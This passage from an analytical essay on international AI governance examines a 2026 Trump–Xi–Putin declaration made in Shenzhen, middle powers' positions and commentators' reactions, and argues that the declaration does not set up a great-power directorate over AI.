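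European governments also want wider rules, though they have not always agreed on the text. At an AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused to sign. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a Security Council meeting in 2026 and urged states to write rules together within the United Nations and to create a global mechanism for governing AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Britain's foreign secretary put more emphasis on domestic measures, saying that governments must ensure AI is safe, make companies transparent and prepare for accidents.

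Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together or suffer the consequences of larger powers' decisions. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

The middle powers differ in what they could do about a two-power rule. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, but they depend on American technology, and Japan and South Korea also rely on American protection. Countries such as Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo object more loudly but have less leverage. A coalition of both groups could make such a rule very hard to enforce, but none exists. The two groups want different things, since a chip supplier may benefit from restrictions that a country without chips resents.

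For now they are objecting to a rule that Washington does not want either. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the same Council meeting that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, and Trump has dismissed concerns about the risks as a "hoax". Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should proceed by consensus. The American and Russian positions both leave little room for a directorate.

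### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, in the first such meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their short declaration does not mention AI, but it comes closer to the language of a directorate than any US–China text. China and the United States, the two governments in the AI dialogue, both published it, each listing its own country first in the title (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026; White House, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

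After a preamble, the declaration has four points.

| Subject | Who decides | What happens to a violator | What third states may do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three "committed to reform the U.N." | The UN's members, for any change to its Charter | Unspecified | Vote on the change | Consultation at most |
| They plan to produce and supply more refined fuel | Each state alone | No agreed penalty | As they like | Closest to parallel restraint, though the promise is to do more |
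| The International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction" | The three set out what the courts must not do | Unspecified | Ignore the demand, as far as the text goes | A directorate's claim without its means |
| A nuclear war "must never be fought", and the three will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks | Each state alone, after talks | No agreed penalty | As they like | Parallel restraint and consultation |

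The United States, China and Russia cannot reform the United Nations by themselves. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, or 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the three can therefore block a reform, but so can Britain or France.

The point about courts is the closest the declaration comes to giving other states an order. None of the three countries belongs to the International Criminal Court, which has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023. The declaration therefore tells a court maintained by about 120 other states how to use its powers. It gives the three no joint means of making the court comply. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court, but did so alone.

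The statement on nuclear war repeats a sentence from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 summit. All five permanent members of the Security Council had endorsed it in January 2022, so the Shenzhen version has two fewer signatories. The promised dialogue is new, but it has no date, agenda or staff.

Overall, the declaration provides for consultation, with some parallel promises. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Putin told reporters it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. Because the group disclaims enforcement, it is not a directorate.

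Some reactions were harsher than the text. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found its attack on international norms and courts the most interesting part, and added, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." His comment fairly describes what the three seem to want on courts, but not the rest of the document, which does not dictate anything.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, was relieved and scornful. He wrote that Shenzhen had not become the "Yalta of Putin's dreams", a reference to the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed the future of Europe. Sybiha had every reason to play down a diplomatic success for Putin, but the text supports him, since it contains nothing about Ukraine. The omission also leaves Ukraine without a promise that the three will consult it before settling anything.

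Several commentators agreed that the leaders had not divided the world between them. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote that even spheres of influence would have been more tangible. In Croucher's view, nearly every commitment protected the signatories from being held to account, repeated an old promise or concerned fuel. In the German Marshall Fund's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen*, Beniamino Irdi judged that the declaration says "practically nothing", and attributed its vagueness on arms control to China's lack of interest while it builds up its nuclear forces.

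Bonnie Glaser took it more seriously in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*. She thought the meeting strengthened a story that Beijing has long promoted, in which the three powers manage international security and everyone else is "on the sidelines". Such a story can matter before any rule exists, because other governments may start adjusting to it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the summit unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three powers would disregard their interests.

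### Why the declaration leaves out AI

The declaration does not explain Russia's omission. A likely reason is that Russia, though one of the three largest nuclear powers, is a minor power in AI. Another is that including Russia in joint decisions on training runs would add a third veto but almost no power to enforce the result. On Coleman's measure, the third veto would halve the group's ability to approve a run.

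Washington and Beijing also have their own channel for discussing AI. On the day of the declaration, Trump and Xi met separately and, by Bessent's account, discussed military AI. If he is right, the two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen but kept it between themselves. The American government also opposes international control of AI, so it had little reason to include the subject in a text with Russia.

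So the declaration is weak evidence for a wider directorate over AI. It shows that the three can agree on a shared dislike of outside control, which is much easier than agreeing to limit themselves. To bind other states legally, they would have to go through the Security Council, where they would need six more votes and no veto from Britain or France. Outside the Council, they would need to control something other states cannot do without, which in AI is mostly chips, and Russia has none to withhold.

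The promised nuclear dialogue is the most likely place for AI to enter three-way talks. Glaser suggests that it could cover crisis communication, military doctrine and the dangers of new technologies. Russia could use it to accept the principle Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, told the Security Council in November 2026 that such decisions must stay strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).
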